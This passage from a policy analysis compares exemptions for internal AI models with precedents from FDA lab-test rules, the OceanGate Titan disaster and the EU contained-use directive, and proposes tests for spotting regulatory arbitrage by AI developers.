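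The FDA tried to end its general policy in 2024. FDA's *Medical Devices; Laboratory Developed Tests* (2024) estimated that the new rule would bring benefits of about $3.5 billion a year and cost about $1.3 billion. But the benefits could have been as low as $1 billion and the costs as high as $3.6 billion, so the agency couldn't rule out a net loss. It also accepted that laboratories might have less money to develop new tests.

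In March 2025, a federal judge in Texas struck down the rule. He held that the FDA could regulate physical devices but not the professional service of testing a sample, just as it can regulate an X-ray machine but not the radiologist who reads the image. He also found it implausible that the whole industry had been breaking the law for nearly fifty years, as the FDA's interpretation implied. The government did not appeal, according to Levenson (2025), and the FDA withdrew the rule that September.

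Congress has considered several bills on the subject and passed none, so federal rules still don't address the clinical validity of most of these tests, which is how accurately a test identifies or predicts a patient's condition. If regulators leave internal AI models alone for a few years, intending to return to them later, courts and companies could likewise come to treat the gap as permanent. A safer statute would state that it covers internal use and then exempt that use from particular duties.

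### Paying passengers on a research submersible

OceanGate took paying customers to the wreck of the Titanic in a submersible called Titan. American law has safety rules for small passenger vessels but treats oceanographic research vessels differently. The US Coast Guard found that OceanGate called its passengers "mission specialists" to claim research status and avoid the passenger rules (Salina Post, 2025). Former mission specialists and employees told investigators that people had joined "purely for a ride in the submersible, not for scientific research".

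In 2017, a Coast Guard Reserve officer warned Stockton Rush, who ran OceanGate, about the status of the company's submersible, Titan. In June 2023, Titan imploded on its way to the wreck of the Titanic, killing Rush and the four others on board. The Coast Guard's investigators said they would have referred Rush's case to the Justice Department if he had survived.

Proper classification might not have saved the passengers. The federal transport safety board's report, *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (NTSB, 2025), attributes the implosion to poor engineering and a flawed analysis of data from hull sensors. It also criticises the regulations and voluntary guidance for such vessels as insufficient. With proper classification, inspectors would have had a better chance of finding the faults, but they would have been applying rules that didn't suit an experimental submersible.

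The Coast Guard's investigators recommended extending federal requirements to all submersibles that make scientific or commercial dives, according to Professional Mariner's *Titan report calls for stronger oversight of submersibles*. They also wanted the Coast Guard to revoke existing research designations for submersibles and reinspect the vessels, The Maritime Executive reports. Their chairman, Jason Neubauer, also called for "clear options for operators who are exploring new concepts", according to PBS. This is a fair argument for a research exemption, because honest inventors need a legal way to test new designs and would be more tempted to use a false label without one.

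A developer could relabel its customers as easily as OceanGate did. If Model B's forty companies were renamed "research partners" but kept paying for the model and using it for ordinary business, they would still be customers. A regulator should therefore look at what the partners do with the model and whether they would still want it if the research ended.

### Laboratories that the law covers before any release

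European Union law regulates genetically modified microorganisms, such as bacteria with altered genes, whether or not they end up in a product. One directive covers their release into the environment. Another, *Directive 2009/41/EC* (2009), covers their contained use in laboratories and factories, so a company that keeps its bacteria indoors is still regulated.

The user must assess the risk and assign the work to one of four classes, from class 1 (little or no risk) to class 4 (high risk). A laboratory must notify the authorities before it first uses its premises for such work. After that, it can start further class 1 projects without another notice, though it must keep records of its assessments. It must notify the authorities of each class 2 project, but can usually begin at once if the premises are already cleared for that class. Work in classes 3 and 4 needs consent. If the premises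 are already cleared for that class, the authorities normally have 45 days to decide. Otherwise, they normally have 90 days.

Suppose a cleared laboratory plans seven class 1 projects, two class 2 projects and one class 3 project. Only the class 3 project has to wait for consent. If Model C's developer had to stop all work for the same 45 days, it would lose about $247 million. The directive's classes would be more useful to AI regulators than its waiting times.

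The directive also produces a record of work that never reaches the market. Each year, national authorities send the European Commission a summary of the class 3 and 4 projects that laboratories have reported to them, including the projects' purpose and risks. Every three years, the authorities also report on their experience with the law. The Commission's *Report on the experience of Member States with Directive 2009/41/EC* (2023) covers accidents, inspections and the number of contained uses from 2019 to 2021. No AI regulator has a comparable record for internal models. But accident figures alone can't show how well the directive works, because nobody knows how many accidents the same laboratories would have had without it.

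AI models would be harder to classify than modified organisms. A biologist can often judge the danger of a modified bacterium from the original organism and the inserted gene, but a developer may not know what a model can do until after training and testing, and new tools can change what it can do. An AI version of the directive would need a basic notice for every frontier model and a way to move a model into a higher class when evidence of danger appeared.

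### When an exemption becomes arbitrage

Regulatory arbitrage means restructuring an activity so that a lighter rule applies, without changing its substance. The table applies this definition to the American cases.

| Case | What changed | What stayed the same | Arbitrage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amaranth | Its contracts moved from NYMEX to ICE | The bet on gas prices | Yes |
| Most laboratories | The number and complexity of their tests | In-house testing | No, they benefited from an existing policy |
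| Theranos | Mainly what Holmes told investors about the law | The tests on patients | Unclear, since the FDA had told her the exemption didn't apply |
| OceanGate | The passengers' title and the vessel's claimed status | Customers paying for a ride | Yes, on the Coast Guard's findings |

The laboratories may be the best precedent for an AI exemption. AI developers already use models internally for months before release, for reasons unrelated to the law. An exemption for internal use could therefore cover increasingly powerful systems even if no company changed its practices to qualify. An expiry date or a cap on computing power would help with this, but a ban on changing practices to qualify would not.

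A workable test of regulatory arbitrage in AI has three conditions: the developer has changed the form of its activity, outsiders receive the same benefits or face the same risks as before, and the change would make little sense without the lighter rule. Keeping a model in-house because it can break into computer networks, or to keep it from competitors, would not meet the third condition, because the developer has a reason to do so regardless of the rule. If the decision were close, though, a rule that applies only on release could still tip it.

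The case is harder when a developer stops selling access to Model B and sells finished work instead. The forty companies send in their problems, the developer's staff run the model, and the companies get the same answers as before. Since no outsider now uses the model, the developer could argue that it no longer "deploys" Model B under California's definition. Drawing on the Texas judgment, its lawyers might argue that it provides a service and not a product. If the change came just before a new duty took effect and had no security benefit, it would probably be arbitrage.

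Motive is difficult to prove. Hunter's remark about ICE became public because Senate investigators obtained Amaranth's messages. Regulators can also look for clustering just below an exemption's limit. Suppose a law exempts models with up to 50 customers. Before it passes, six models have between 41 and 50 customers and six have between 51 and 60. A year later, the numbers are eleven and one. That would suggest that developers were limiting their customer lists to stay exempt, even if nobody had written it down. Real numbers will rarely be this clear, however, because there are so few frontier developers.

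The developers of the best-known unreleased models, such as Mythos Preview and OpenAI's research prototype, have given reasons other than regulation for not releasing them. Anthropic also shut down two models in June, but it did so to obey an export order, not to move to a lighter rule.

In 2024, Meta said it would not release a multimodal Llama model in the EU because the regulatory environment there was unpredictable. It planned to release the model elsewhere, so it was avoiding one market rather than keeping the model internal.

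None of these cases shows a developer keeping a model in-house to escape regulation. That is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because a company that did so would have little reason to announce it. California's law has also been in force only since January 2026, and it adds only light duties when a model is released.
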